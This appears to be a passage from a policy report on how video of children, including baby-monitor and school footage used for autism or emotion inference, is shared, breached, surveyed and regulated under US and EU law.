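It can also be unclear who may use the footage. In *AI Baby Monitors and Consent*, rawveg quotes a clause in Nanit's terms that gives the company a perpetual, transferable licence to "User Content", and interprets it as covering the overhead video of a sleeping infant. That interpretation is uncertain because Nanit's 2022 privacy policy uses the same phrase for material that customers share through public features. Cradlewise avoids this ambiguity by stating that video and sound from its crib are not user content.

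Baby monitor companies can also share data with researchers. Nanit's *Privacy Notice for Research Participants* describes a study with Oxford Brookes University that links babies' sleep data to questionnaires completed by their parents. Parents have to consent, and can withdraw only until the analysis begins. Nanit removes direct identifiers such as email addresses before sharing the data, and the university keeps it for ten years. The questionnaire asks for a postcode and the child's age in months, birth order and birth weight. If those answers stayed in the shared file, a relative or neighbour might recognise the family.

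All these companies sell their products as aids to sleep and reassurance, and Cradlewise states that its crib is not a medical device. The footage can still contain medical information. The assessors in the infant movement study worked from five-second clips, and a monitor may record thousands of such moments in a baby's first months. None of the terms shows that a company screens for cerebral palsy or autism, but a policy that allows "research" or "new products" could permit such screening.

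### When recordings escape

When many customers store their recordings with one supplier, a single break-in can expose all of those recordings. In March 2021, hackers gained access to about 150,000 cameras run by customers of Verkada, an American security company, and could watch live video from schools, hospitals, prisons and businesses. Verkada also offered a tool for searching footage by a person's face or clothing, which could make its customers' footage much easier to search than ordinary video.

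The hackers got in through the supplier, so even a school with strong passwords and careful staff was exposed. In 2024 Verkada settled a US government case by agreeing to pay $2.95 million and improve its security, although the penalty was for unlawful marketing emails.

The attack on the Kido nursery chain in September 2025 affected fewer people but harmed them more directly. Hackers stole information about roughly 8,000 children, including names, photographs and home addresses. They published some of the children's profiles online, demanded a ransom and telephoned parents to pressure the company. After a public outcry, they took the profiles down and said they had deleted the data, but nobody outside the group could confirm this. In October, police arrested two 17-year-olds.

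The photographs taken by the Kido hackers came with names, so the hackers did not need face recognition to identify the children. Anyone who copied the profiles could also compare the labelled faces with anonymous recordings. Matching would work best for recordings made at around the same time as the photographs, because young children's faces change quickly.

### Keeping the footage on the device

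The simplest protection against such a theft is not to send the footage anywhere. In on-device processing, the camera or tablet analyses each frame itself, sends only a result such as "baby awake", and can then delete the picture. Someone who broke into the company's servers would find these results instead of video.

A company that never receives the footage can't easily use it to improve its software, however. Federated learning is meant to solve this problem. The company sends a copy of its model to every device. Each device trains its copy on local data and sends back only the changes to the model's internal numbers, called an update. The server averages the updates from all *N* devices and sends out the improved model:

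average update = (update₁ + update₂ + … + updateₙ) ÷ N

If three tablets calculated changes of +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1 to one of the model's numbers, the server would change that number by +0.1. A real model has millions of such numbers, and the process repeats many times.

*Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments* (Gutiérrez, Villegas-Ch and Luján-Mora, 2025) tested this approach on 150 university students in Ecuador. The students were aged 18 to 25, so the study provides little evidence of how well the software would work on children, but it clearly shows where information goes in a system of this kind.

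The students used their own phones, tablets and laptops. One model analysed facial expressions, another the voice, and a third what the student wrote on Moodle, an online learning platform. The system combined the three results into a single label, such as happiness, motivation, stress or anxiety. The devices encrypted their updates before sending them, and the researchers report that images of faces never left the devices.

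The researchers report that 87% of the system's labels were correct, close to the 90% they give for a system that collects everything in one place. Two specialists in educational psychology checked 120 of the system's labels for students' writing and agreed with about 85% of those for happiness but only 70% of those for anxiety. This check did not directly test whether faces reveal feelings, which the researchers assume from the start. Part of the voice model's training material also came from professional actors, so the model learned partly from performed emotions.

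The paper also reports that participation rose by 15% and grades by 12% after the system was introduced. It compared one semester with another, so easier courses or a different mix of assignments could have produced some of the improvement.

Local processing protected the students in some ways. A hacker who broke into the central server would not have found their faces or voices, and nobody could have reused those recordings to train a different product. The encryption would also have stopped an outsider from reading the updates in transit.

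Updates can still leak information to whoever runs the server, because the server has to decrypt them before averaging. In laboratory tests on other systems, researchers have rebuilt recognisable training pictures from a single update. Secure aggregation makes this harder. Two devices share a secret number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The number cancels out in the total, so the server can calculate the average without revealing what either device sent.

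The system is built to draw conclusions about students, and its privacy protections do not hide them. Gutiérrez and colleagues write that teachers see only general patterns for the class, but a sample screen in the paper shows a teacher's view of a single forum post, labelled with an emotion such as anxiety and a confidence score. The paper treats the student as anonymous, though a teacher who reads the post may well recognise who wrote it. The researchers also plotted each student's grades against that student's main emotion, which they could not have done if every individual result had stayed on the student's device.

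Teachers liked being able to notice anxiety in students who had not mentioned it. In a school, this could lead a teacher to offer help early, but it could also reveal something a pupil had decided not to tell the school. The label might also be wrong. A more private design would show the result only to the pupil, with a suggestion of whom to talk to. The school would then learn of the anxiety only if the pupil chose to share it, so it would have much less reason to buy the system.

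## Surveys and choices: what families and young people accept

When researchers have given families a choice, most have agreed to share full video of their children, but about a third have preferred a less revealing option when one was available. In surveys, roughly half of US parents say they worry about face recognition at school. Nearly all of this evidence comes from parents and teenagers, and none of the studies below asked a child younger than about 14.

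### The choice in Autism & Beyond

Researchers at Duke University ran the Autism & Beyond study entirely through an iPhone app. *Automatic emotion and attention analysis of young children at home* (Egger, Dawson and colleagues, 2018) reports on the 1,756 families with children aged one to six who took part over a year. A parent or other carer gave consent on the phone, answered questionnaires, and showed the child up to four short films while the camera recorded the child's face. The carer could upload to Duke either the full videos or only the facial landmarks, which software on the phone extracted.

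Of the 1,756 carers, 1,135 (64.6%) agreed to upload full video and 621 (35.4%) chose landmarks only. In the full-video group, 232 never showed their child a film, so only 903 families, about half of the total, had any video to upload. The paper's summary mentions 4,441 uploaded videos, but 1,616 of those were sets of landmarks.

Carers were somewhat more willing to share full video if the child had an autism diagnosis or a high score on a screening questionnaire (69.6%, compared with 62.4% of other carers). The researchers did not ask why. These families may have hoped to gain more from the research. Most of them also already had a diagnosis, so the video was less likely to reveal anything new.

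Carers who chose landmarks kept the child's image private, but the landmarks could still reveal signs of autism. The app had no setting for families who accepted filming but did not want software to analyse their child. Egger and colleagues hoped eventually to do all the analysis on the phone, so that nobody would need to upload a video.

The families were far from typical. A quarter of the carers reported that their child had autism, compared with about 1 in 68 US children at the time. All of them had an iPhone, and 63% had a college degree. The app was also downloaded 13,889 times, about eight times for every family that took part. Counting everyone who downloaded it without joining as unwilling to share full video would lower the share willing to do so from 65% to 8%, while counting them all as willing would raise it to 96%. Neither extreme is likely, and many of those people may have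 had no child of the right age, since Apple had publicised the app. But with a range this wide, the 65% is weak evidence of what families who did not take part would accept.

### Permission to share research video

Parents were even more willing to share recordings from a study of how babies swallow and inhale household dust. Boor, Adolph and colleagues (2026), in *A transdisciplinary process-oriented approach to evaluate infant exposure to indoor dust*, filmed infants aged 3 to 24 months at home for an hour, then asked their parents for permission to share the recordings through Databrary, the restricted video library described earlier. The figures cover the first 176 sessions.

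| Permission | New York | West Lafayette, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised researchers may use the recording | 98% | 100% |
| Researchers may also show excerpts publicly for education | 75% | 24% |

The second row shows that parents distinguish between audiences. In Indiana, every family trusted researchers with the recording, yet three quarters did not want strangers to see even a short excerpt. This fits Nissenbaum's theory that the recipient matters. The paper does not explain why the two places differed so much. Parents in a small city may expect someone to recognise them, or the researchers at the two sites may have asked differently.

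The near-unanimous answers in the first row came from volunteer families who were each paid $100 and had already let a stranger film their home. A parent who strongly disliked being recorded would probably not have signed up, so the level of agreement is less surprising than it looks.

The parents also had little reason to think about health inferences. In their quoted introduction to the visit, the researchers mention motor skills, opportunities for learning and safety hazards such as stairs, but not that software might later use the same footage to estimate a baby's risk of autism or cerebral palsy. Estimating those risks was not the study's purpose, but approved Databrary users may have other purposes.

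The 98% to 100% here is higher than the 65% in Autism & Beyond, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show whether parents become more cautious when they know a study is about autism. Families in Autism & Beyond never met a researcher, received the request on a phone, and could take part fully without sending a picture. A proper test, which none of these studies ran, would ask similar parents for the same permission and mention the possible health inference to only half of them, chosen at random.

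### Cameras and face recognition in schools

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, regularly surveys parents, pupils and teachers. *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025) reports its summer 2024 online survey, which included 1,028 parents of children in grades 6 to 12 (about ages 11 to 18). The next table shows the share of parents who were very or somewhat concerned about each of four technologies, and the share of teachers who said their school used it.

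| Technology | Parents concerned | Teachers reporting use |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking pupils' location through phones, laptops or digital hall passes | 63% | 26% |
| Software that watches pupils remotely during exams to detect cheating | 61% | 35% |
| Cameras with face recognition | 47% | 31% |
| Wearable panic buttons | 34% | 24% |

Exam software is the closest of these to the video analysis health researchers use. CDT described it to parents as AI that monitors a pupil's home surroundings and body movements. More parents worried about the software than about face recognition at the school entrance, perhaps because it monitors the home or a mistake could lead to an accusation of cheating.

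CDT also asked parents what they would do if a school used AI "instead of human input" to confirm their child's identity from biometric information, such as a fingerprint or face scan. More than half (53%) said they would opt their child out, 35% said they would not, and 12% were unsure. The phrase "instead of human input" probably raised the opt-out figure. Opting out in a survey also takes no effort, whereas parents at Chelmer Valley High School had to return a slip to do so.

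The answers varied with the technology's purpose. Only 42% would opt out of AI used for safety, such as weapon detection. Most parents seem to want a say even if they would not refuse. When CDT asked about AI that guides decisions on a child's learning, 89% wanted the school to notify them before adopting it, and 81% thought it extremely or very important that parents could give their views.

Some differences between groups of parents are too uncertain to interpret. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gave a certain answer, the usual margin of error is:

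margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For an answer near 50%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for all 1,028 parents and nearly 9 for the 126 Black parents. In the survey, 50% of Black parents, 56% of Hispanic parents and 43% of white parents were concerned about face-recognition cameras. Only the difference between Hispanic and white parents was statistically significant.

The 2024 survey did not report pupils' views on cameras, but an earlier one did. According to Biometric Update's *As US schools rush into facial recognition, parents and students remain concerned*, CDT found in late 2023 that 55% of students and 58% of parents were concerned about face recognition at school entrances, and 56% of students and 60% of parents about AI cameras that detect unusual movements. These cameras might single out a child with tics or repetitive movements, though it is unclear from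 the article whether CDT mentioned this to respondents.

Parents' reported concern about face-recognition cameras fell from 58% to 47% in less than a year, but CDT changed the question between the two surveys. In 2024 it combined separate 2023 questions about recognising people and detecting unusual movements into one item about keeping pupils safe. Some of the fall may still be real, because parents' general concern about student data also fell.

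Another poll asked a broader question and got a much lower figure. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against school surveillance, commissioned YouGov to survey 502 students aged 14 to 18 for its report *Digital Dystopia*. It reports that 26% were concerned about what schools and technology companies would do with surveillance data. This is compatible with the 55% in the CDT survey, because a student can dislike a camera at the door without having thought about where the data goes. Nearly all the students in the ACLU's focus groups said that surveillance had affected how they dealt with staff and friends, but a few focus groups cannot show how common that is.

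### Screening for autism and other conditions

Parents are more enthusiastic when analysis might help their own child. In *Parent attitudes towards predictive testing for autism*, researchers interviewed 30 parents who had an older autistic child and 25 who did not. Almost all were interested in a test that would predict autism in the first year of life, mainly because it could lead to earlier help. Some would want the test only if they were already worried. The interviews were about prediction in general, so they do not show whether parents would accept video as the method.

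*Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Powered Tools for Early Autism Screening in Egypt* (Yogarajah, Metwally and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups about AI screening tools in general, held with 21 parents of young autistic children and 28 health professionals. Nine parents expressed support for the tools, and 17 brought up the privacy and security of their data. The 12 parents who did not express support were not necessarily opposed, because each figure includes only the parents who brought up that topic.

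Many parents in the groups saw both benefits and risks. One mother said an app might let her see a doctor sooner "instead of waiting for years". A father asked how he would know that nobody would misuse the data, and said he did not want it shared without his consent. Stigma was a practical reason for caution, since 11 of the 21 parents described a fear of being judged. Psychologists in the study also linked worries about privacy to the risk that a child would be labelled.

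There is less evidence about screening for behavioural and mental-health problems. Kalanadhabhatta, Mateo Santana and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-stakeholder Perspectives on Mental Health Screening Tools for Children*, interviewed 26 parents of preschool children and analysed written comments from clinicians who had read about EarlyScreen. In this tablet game, a child picks cakes for customers who sometimes react badly. The app films the child's face and movements during this mild frustration and predicts the risk of problems such as ADHD and severe temper loss. Parents and clinicians thought home screening could widen access and take some pressure off parents. They also worried about trust, possible harm and how an app would fit in with ordinary care.

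People can accept screening without fully understanding it. *We did everything by phone* reports interviews with mothers in Kathmandu who had used a smartphone app that helps doctors screen babies for cerebral palsy. The mothers found the app easy to use, but according to the researchers, they had a limited understanding of the screening and relied on their trust in doctors. Some were anxious while they waited for the follow-up. Such trust is reasonable when a doctor will see the video and act on it, but it doesn't show whether the same mothers would accept a company or a school analysing videos of their children.

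### Which inferences people expect

People can object to an inference only if they know it is possible. In *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 adults in China, most of them students, about what vision-language models could infer from videos the participants had posted on social media. The study did not include children, and the participants were talking about themselves.

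Fourteen of the 17 participants expected a model to infer where a video was filmed, and 13 mentioned age or gender. Fewer mentioned income (seven), occupation (five) or education (five). Even the inferences they expected could be more precise than they had imagined. One participant was "dumbfounded" when a model named the street from a photograph of a pigeon.

None of the answers in the paper is about a model inferring a health condition, although the researchers list health status in their introduction as something such models may detect. The only medical example is a participant who blurred a picture for an online consultation so that just the relevant part was visible, and who therefore knew exactly which health information they were sharing. The lack of answers about health inferences is weak evidence that people overlook them, because the researchers based the interviews on a set list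 of personal attributes from earlier work. People asked directly about health might well have said they expected such inferences.

Seven participants blurred or edited parts of their videos, and ten avoided posting certain material, such as their face, their home or local landmarks. These precautions make sense for someone worried about being located or identified. A parent who followed them would cover the street sign and perhaps the child's face, but the clip would still show all the child's movements, and autism software can work from movements alone. One participant pointed out that hiding details throughout several minutes of video takes far more effort than editing a photograph.

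### Children's and autistic people's own answers

Parents and teenagers gave similar answers about school cameras, but they differed on online monitoring. In the 2024 CDT survey, 62% of parents were comfortable with schools monitoring pupils' online activity, compared with 49% of the 1,316 high-school students. Among LGBTQ+ students, 35% were comfortable with it, compared with 55% of other students. Students with something private that monitoring could expose may judge it differently from their classmates, and their parents may not know there is anything to expose.

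Disabled students may have similar reasons for caution. In the same survey, 57% of students with a formal plan for special education or disability support were concerned about the privacy of their school data, compared with 46% of students without one. The question did not mention video, and such plans cover many conditions besides autism and ADHD. At schools that monitor students' online activity, 33% of students with a plan, compared with 27% of those without, said that they or another student had got into trouble for how they reacted when confronted about what the monitoring found.

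Babies and toddlers, whom autism researchers most want to film, cannot answer questions about privacy. A six-year-old can say whether they mind being filmed, and a ten-year-old could probably discuss who should see the recording. None of these studies surveyed children of either age, so the studies' only evidence of what younger children would accept is parents' guesses.

These studies also did not ask autistic people whether software should look for autism in a child's home video, or whether researchers may keep using recordings made of them as young children. Some of the people in the older recordings are now adults, so researchers could ask them. *Feasibility and Acceptability of an AI-Driven Conversational Platform* comes closest to covering autistic people's views, but it concerns a chatbot that collects an adult's history before an autism assessment, and it involves no video.

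## Laws and enforcement: consent, minimisation, retention and deletion

Companies have to respect a family's wishes only where a law requires it. A hypothetical app, sold to parents in the United States and Europe, shows how far the main laws go. The app films a six-year-old girl while she plays a game on a tablet, converts the video into skeleton data, and uses that data to produce a score for autism. In the US, her legal protection depends mostly on who runs the app and who supplies the video, whereas in Europe it depends more on what the data reveals.

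### The US children's privacy rule

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) covers commercial websites and online services that collect personal information from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it through a rule. The agency's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended that rule and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. In August 2026, TikTok agreed to pay $400 million over claims that it had illegally collected information from children under 13, according to Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*.

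The app company must tell a parent what it collects and why, and obtain verifiable consent before it films the girl. One approved way to verify the parent uses face recognition. Software compares the parent's photo ID with a picture of the parent's face, trained staff confirm the match, and the company promptly deletes both images.

The eCFR's current *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* counts any video containing a child's image as personal information. The 2025 amendments added biometric identifiers that "can be used" to recognise someone automatically, such as facial templates, voiceprints and gait patterns. A facial template is the kind of face embedding that recognition software compares. If the app makes one, the rule covers it even if the company never tries to recognise the girl.

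Several companies wanted the rule to cover only identifiers that an operator uses for recognition. The FTC refused, because operators could then collect sensitive data and keep it for later, and it would be harder to prove that they had used it for recognition. What counts as biometric data has also been disputed in Illinois, where the biometric privacy law lets individuals sue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *When is a Biometric No Longer a Biometric?* describes a lawsuit there over whether "facial geometry" covers software that detects where a toothbrush is in someone's mouth.

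### The words that the FTC dropped

In its 2024 draft, the FTC had also listed "data derived from voice data, gait data, or facial data". Companies objected that this phrase was vague, would cover data that doesn't identify anyone, and could hold back virtual reality, educational products and speech apps for disabled people. The FTC removed it because it might include data that cannot currently be used to identify and contact a particular person. It named gait patterns and facial templates instead, so that the definition would still cover derived data that can be used that way.

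Under the draft, a parent could have argued that the joint positions in the girl's skeleton data were covered because they were taken from her movements. Now the parent has to show that someone could recognise her from them. The movement experiments described earlier suggest that this is often possible for adults, but there is almost no such evidence for six-year-olds, so the company could plausibly argue that her data falls outside the definition. If recognition methods improve, the same data could later fall within it.

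The rule protects the skeleton data while the company stores it under the girl's account, because information collected online from a child counts as personal when the operator combines it with an identifier, such as a name or device number. But if the company removes the account details and keeps thousands of children's skeleton data to train its next model, the rule's limits on use, storage and disclosure no longer apply unless the data counts as a biometric identifier. A group of state attorneys general asked the FTC to cover information that could reasonably be linked to a child, but the FTC declined to extend the rule that far.

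It is also unclear whether the autism score counts as personal information under COPPA. One consumer group wanted parents to have the right to know about inferences and delete them, because of the risk of stigma and discrimination. Industry groups wanted the FTC to confirm that inferences were not covered. The FTC kept the old wording. It agreed that inferred data can be sensitive, but concluded that COPPA cannot cover inferences drawn from information collected from someone other than the child. The girl's score comes from her own video, so COPPA is more likely to cover it, especially if the company stores it with her name. Even if the score is not personal information, producing it is a use of the video, and the company has to explain that use to the parent beforehand.

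The FTC takes a wider view under its general power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. According to the law firm Benesch, an FTC policy statement on biometric information includes characteristic movements such as gait, and data derived from images. A company that lied about what it does with stick figures could therefore face a case, whatever the age of the person filmed. But that power does not require a company to ask a parent's permission first.

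### Separate consent and time limits

A parent can now agree to the app but refuse to let the company share the girl's data. The company needs separate consent for any third-party disclosure that isn't integral to the service, and it can't make the girl's participation depend on that consent. The FTC states that disclosing data to train or develop AI is not integral.

If the app sends the video to a cloud provider that uses it only to calculate the score, the provider is supporting the service and the parent's general consent is enough. If the provider also keeps the clip to improve its own model, the app company needs the parent's separate consent. The app company doesn't need separate consent to train its own model, but it must still disclose that use and obtain the parent's general consent.

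Some companies warned that parents would tire of repeated requests and that the change would hinder independent research. The FTC replied that a second request lets parents make a more deliberate choice. It allowed companies to ask at the start or when a child first tries a feature that shares data, as long as the parent takes a distinct action to agree.

The rule also forbids companies from keeping children's personal information indefinitely. The app company must publish a written policy that states why it collects the data, its business need for keeping it, and a time frame for deleting it. Games companies wanted to keep scores and purchases without a limit, and others cited security, fraud prevention and lifetime subscriptions as reasons for keeping data. The FTC answered that they could set a reasonable period for each purpose, for example a fixed time after a child last uses the service.

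The weakness is that the company chooses the purposes. The FTC's draft would have barred it from keeping data "for a secondary purpose", but the FTC dropped those words because they caused confusion. The app company can therefore list "improving our software" as well as "calculating the score" and keep the video for longer. A regulator could challenge an unreasonable period, but the rule sets no maximum.

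COPPA's data minimisation rule is narrow too. A company may not make a child disclose more than is reasonably necessary to take part in an activity. The privacy group EPIC asked for a stricter storage limit that would let companies keep only what was necessary and proportionate to the service requested, but the FTC considered the existing protections sufficient.

### Whom COPPA leaves out

COPPA covers information collected *from* a child. If a girl uses an app herself, her video qualifies. If her father films her and uploads the clip through his own account, the information comes from him and the rule probably doesn't apply, even though the footage may be identical and she is no better able to consent to it. Most of the home-video systems described earlier depend on a parent filming with a phone, so COPPA would often not cover the recordings that autism software needs. It also wouldn't cover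 videos that researchers collect from a parent's YouTube account.

The rule protects only children under 13. It also excludes non-profit organisations that are exempt from the FTC's general powers, so it does not apply to many universities and charities that run autism studies. The FTC postponed new rules for educational technology to avoid conflict with changes the Department of Education was planning. Under the FTC's existing guidance, a school can consent in the parents' place if the company uses the data only for education.

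### Where health and education law stop

HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, doesn't always protect an autism score, though many parents would expect it to. Its protection depends on who holds the record, and it covers most healthcare providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle records for them. HIPAA applies if the girl's hospital provides the app, but generally not if her parents buy the same app from an online store.

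HIPAA also stops applying once a hospital has properly de-identified its data. The simplest method is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, full-face photographs and biometric identifiers such as voiceprints. The list doesn't name joint positions, but it ends with a general category for other unique characteristics. A hospital could decide that stick figures fall outside that category and release them with the diagnoses attached. It cannot use this method if it actually knows that the remaining information could identify a patient, so a careful hospital should hesitate given the results of recognition experiments.

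FERPA, the main privacy law in schools, applies to those that receive federal education funding. If the girl's school keeps her score in her record, her parents can see it and ask for a correction. The school generally needs consent to disclose the score, though it can share records with a contractor that does work for it. FERPA doesn't require consent to make the recording or calculate the score, and it gives parents no general right to have a record deleted. The Supreme Court decided in 2002 that families cannot sue under FERPA.

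Other laws fill part of this gap. A school needs parental consent before it formally evaluates a child for special education. Federal law also restricts analyses or evaluations that reveal a pupil's psychological problems, if they are part of a programme funded by the Department of Education. A school that bought an "engagement" tool with its own money might trigger neither rule.

| Who runs the autism app | Main US protection | Important limit |
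|---|---|---|
| A company, with the child using the app | COPPA | The score and detached skeleton data may not count as personal information |
| A company, with a parent uploading the video | The general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and some state laws | COPPA probably does not apply |
| A hospital or its contractor | HIPAA | Protection ends after proper de-identification |
| A publicly funded school or its contractor | FERPA | No general requirement of consent to film, and no general right to deletion |
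| A university research team | Ethics review and research consent | COPPA usually does not apply |

Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 deals with inferences much more directly, because its definition of health data includes information that a company derives from non-health data, for example by machine learning. A parent in Seattle who uploaded a clip could therefore ask the company to delete the resulting autism score, a right that parents in states without such a law may not have.

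### When an inference is health data in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people of all ages and applies to most organisations, including non-profits. It bans the processing of health data unless an exception applies. Under its preamble, health data includes information about disability and disease risk, so an autism score linked to a named child clearly qualifies. The girl's movements become specially protected biometric data only if someone processes them to identify her uniquely. Her skeleton data may therefore get special protection because of what it reveals about her health.

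The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly interpreted such protection broadly. In 2022 it ruled on a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. It held that a partner's name can indirectly reveal sexual orientation, so publishing it counts as processing specially protected data. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. The protection therefore also covers a child whom the app wrongly labels autistic.

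Information can also count as health data when its link to a person's health is only probable. A 2024 case concerned a German pharmacist who had sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. The court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, thought the link to the customer's health was too uncertain because the customer might have been buying for somebody else. He warned that a very broad definition could turn much ordinary shopping data into health data. The court disagreed, and held that the order details were health data even though the medicines were only probably for the customer.

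Szpunar's worry applies even more strongly to video. If software can estimate autism from any clip of a child playing, every birthday video might seem to be health data. The most workable test is what somebody does with the clip. Keeping it in a family album does not assess anyone's health, but running it through an app built to produce an autism score plainly does. Cases in between are harder, and the court has not decided one such as a nursery storing ordinary footage with a company whose software could screen it.

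The obvious exception for the app company is explicit consent, which a parent would have to give for a six-year-old. Hospitals can instead rely on the exception for diagnosis and care under professional secrecy. A company that trawls public videos may not be able to rely on the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", because the girl's father posted the clip, not the girl herself, and showing her at play doesn't clearly make her neurological condition public.

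In 2023 the court also ruled that a German credit agency was making an automated decision when it produced a score that a lender relied on heavily. By the same reasoning, if a private school relied heavily on the girl's autism score to reject her, the company that produced the score could be responsible as well as the school.

### Collecting less and keeping it for less time

The GDPR's minimisation principle applies to everything an organisation does with personal data. The app company may collect only what is adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose. If the tablet can extract the joint positions itself, the company has to explain why it needs the video.

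In the Geneva study described earlier, adding the soundtrack to the stick figures produced only one more correct answer among the 40 autistic children and one more among the 40 others. That small difference is a weak reason to record everything said in a family's living room, even if a company argues that full recordings give better results. The company would have a stronger case for keeping some video if clinicians had to check the software's mistakes.

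The GDPR requires storage to end when the purpose does, but sets no fixed period. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that data minimisation prevents a social network from using all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without a time limit. The principle also applies to an app developer who wants to keep a child's recordings for unspecified improvements, although the case concerned adults and advertising.

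Researchers object that early deletion stops others from checking a result or using an old recording to answer a new question. The GDPR partly addresses this objection by allowing longer storage for scientific research with suitable safeguards. Researchers also need sensitive data to find out whether software works worse for some groups, as the Duke app appeared to do for Black children. According to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026), the 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act added a legal basis for using specially protected data to detect such bias.

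### Changes still under negotiation

EU governments agreed on a position on a revised GDPR on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026; Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The revision is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow.

According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the governments' text would let companies develop and run AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" that outweighs people's interests. People could still object. Health data could remain in training material only if it got there incidentally. A company that found it would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

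The autism app could not use this exception, because it collects health data on purpose. A company training a general video model might be able to, if its videos happened to include children whose condition software could infer. The exception would be awkward to enforce, because the company would first have to notice that a clip reveals a child's health, and checking with a classifier would create more health data.

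The text would also treat data stripped of names as non-personal for a recipient who can't identify the people in it. A laboratory that received the girl's stick figure could then say that the GDPR doesn't apply, provided it couldn't recognise her. If the laboratory passed the file to her school, which has other videos of her, the file could become personal data again.

In *AI*, the privacy group noyb calls the agreement "digital expropriation" and argues that it creates massive loopholes for AI companies. Defenders of the agreement can reply that many companies already rely on legitimate interest, and that the right to object would remain. White points out in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments also kept the existing definition of personal data. For children, though, a right to object is a weak substitute for being asked for consent, because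 parents can use it only if they know that a company has the video.

### The ban on emotion recognition in education

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which the Act defines to include physical and behavioural features even if they don't identify anyone. A camera system like 4 Little Trees, which labelled Hong Kong pupils happy or angry, would almost certainly be illegal in a European classroom.

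The ban survived the European Union's amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the changes withdrew nothing already in force and added two banned practices. The new bans concern sexual imagery and start on 2 December 2026 under the amended Act.

The ban probably does not cover an autism score, because autism is not an emotion. It wouldn't apply if the girl used the app at home or in a hospital, because neither is an educational institution. In a school, it might apply to an app that first labelled her as anxious or happy and used those labels to calculate the score, because that app would be inferring emotions. An app that only counted how often she turned when her name was called would not be.

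The company might then rely on the medical exception, but the European Commission interprets this exception narrowly in its February 2025 guidelines. The Commission accepts emotion recognition that assists autistic pupils, but not systems for detecting depression or burnout in schools. A diagnostic tool controlled by a clinician would have a much better claim to the exception than one that a head teacher used to monitor everyone. The safety exception is also narrow and does not cover a general wish to look after pupils' wellbeing. The guidelines are influential but not binding, so a court could read the Act differently.

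Whether this ban covers an attention score depends on how the software produces it. The Commission considers it illegal for a school to use emotion recognition to infer pupils' interest or attention, but does not apply the ban to software that only tracks where a student looks during an online exam. A seller could therefore remove the word "emotion" and report the share of a lesson that a pupil spent looking at the board. That could be legal under the ban, but it would still penalise an autistic child who listens better while looking away.

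The Act separately bans using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, but this ban doesn't cover health or disability. Software that infers autism is instead likely to count as "high-risk", which means its makers have to manage risks, test their data and provide for human oversight. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, these duties begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

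The EU delayed those duties partly because the technical standards were late. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the delay only postpones the problem. For families, the problem with the delay is that an autism app can reach the market before the Act's main duties apply to it, although the GDPR and the rules on medical devices already apply.

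### Deleting footage, features and models

When a parent asks an app company to delete all of a child's data, the company may hold that data in three forms: the video, the features extracted from it (such as joint positions and embeddings), and a model trained on both. Deleting the video leaves the other two intact. The FTC has required companies to delete all three, but mostly as a penalty for breaking the law.

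The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had misled customers about face recognition and kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. The FTC's 2021 order required the company to delete those people's photos and videos, the face embeddings of users who had not expressly agreed to them, and the recognition models it had developed with customers' pictures.

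The leading case on children's data concerns Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight, owned by WW International (formerly Weight Watchers). The FTC alleged that children could sign up without a parent by claiming to be at least 13. Hundreds later changed their birth dates to show they were younger, yet kept their accounts. The company also kept children's data indefinitely unless a parent asked the company to delete it. Under the 2022 settlement, WW paid $1.5 million and had to delete the illegally collected data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

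| FTC case | Footage or other original data | Extracted data | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos and videos from closed accounts | Face embeddings made without express consent | Face-recognition models |
| Kurbo, 2022 | Data collected illegally from children | – | Algorithms derived from that data |
| Ring, 2023 | Older customer videos | Face embeddings | Models derived from videos that staff had unlawfully reviewed |
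| Edmodo, 2023 | Pupils' data held without proper consent | – | Models developed with that data |

The FTC's 2023 case against Amazon shows why extracted data needs its own rule. Parents had asked Amazon to delete recordings of their children talking to Alexa, its voice assistant. The FTC alleged that Amazon sometimes deleted the sound but kept the written transcript, much as a company might erase the girl's video but keep her skeleton data. Amazon denied breaking the law and settled for $25 million. The settlement also barred it from improving its products with recordings that customers had asked it to delete.

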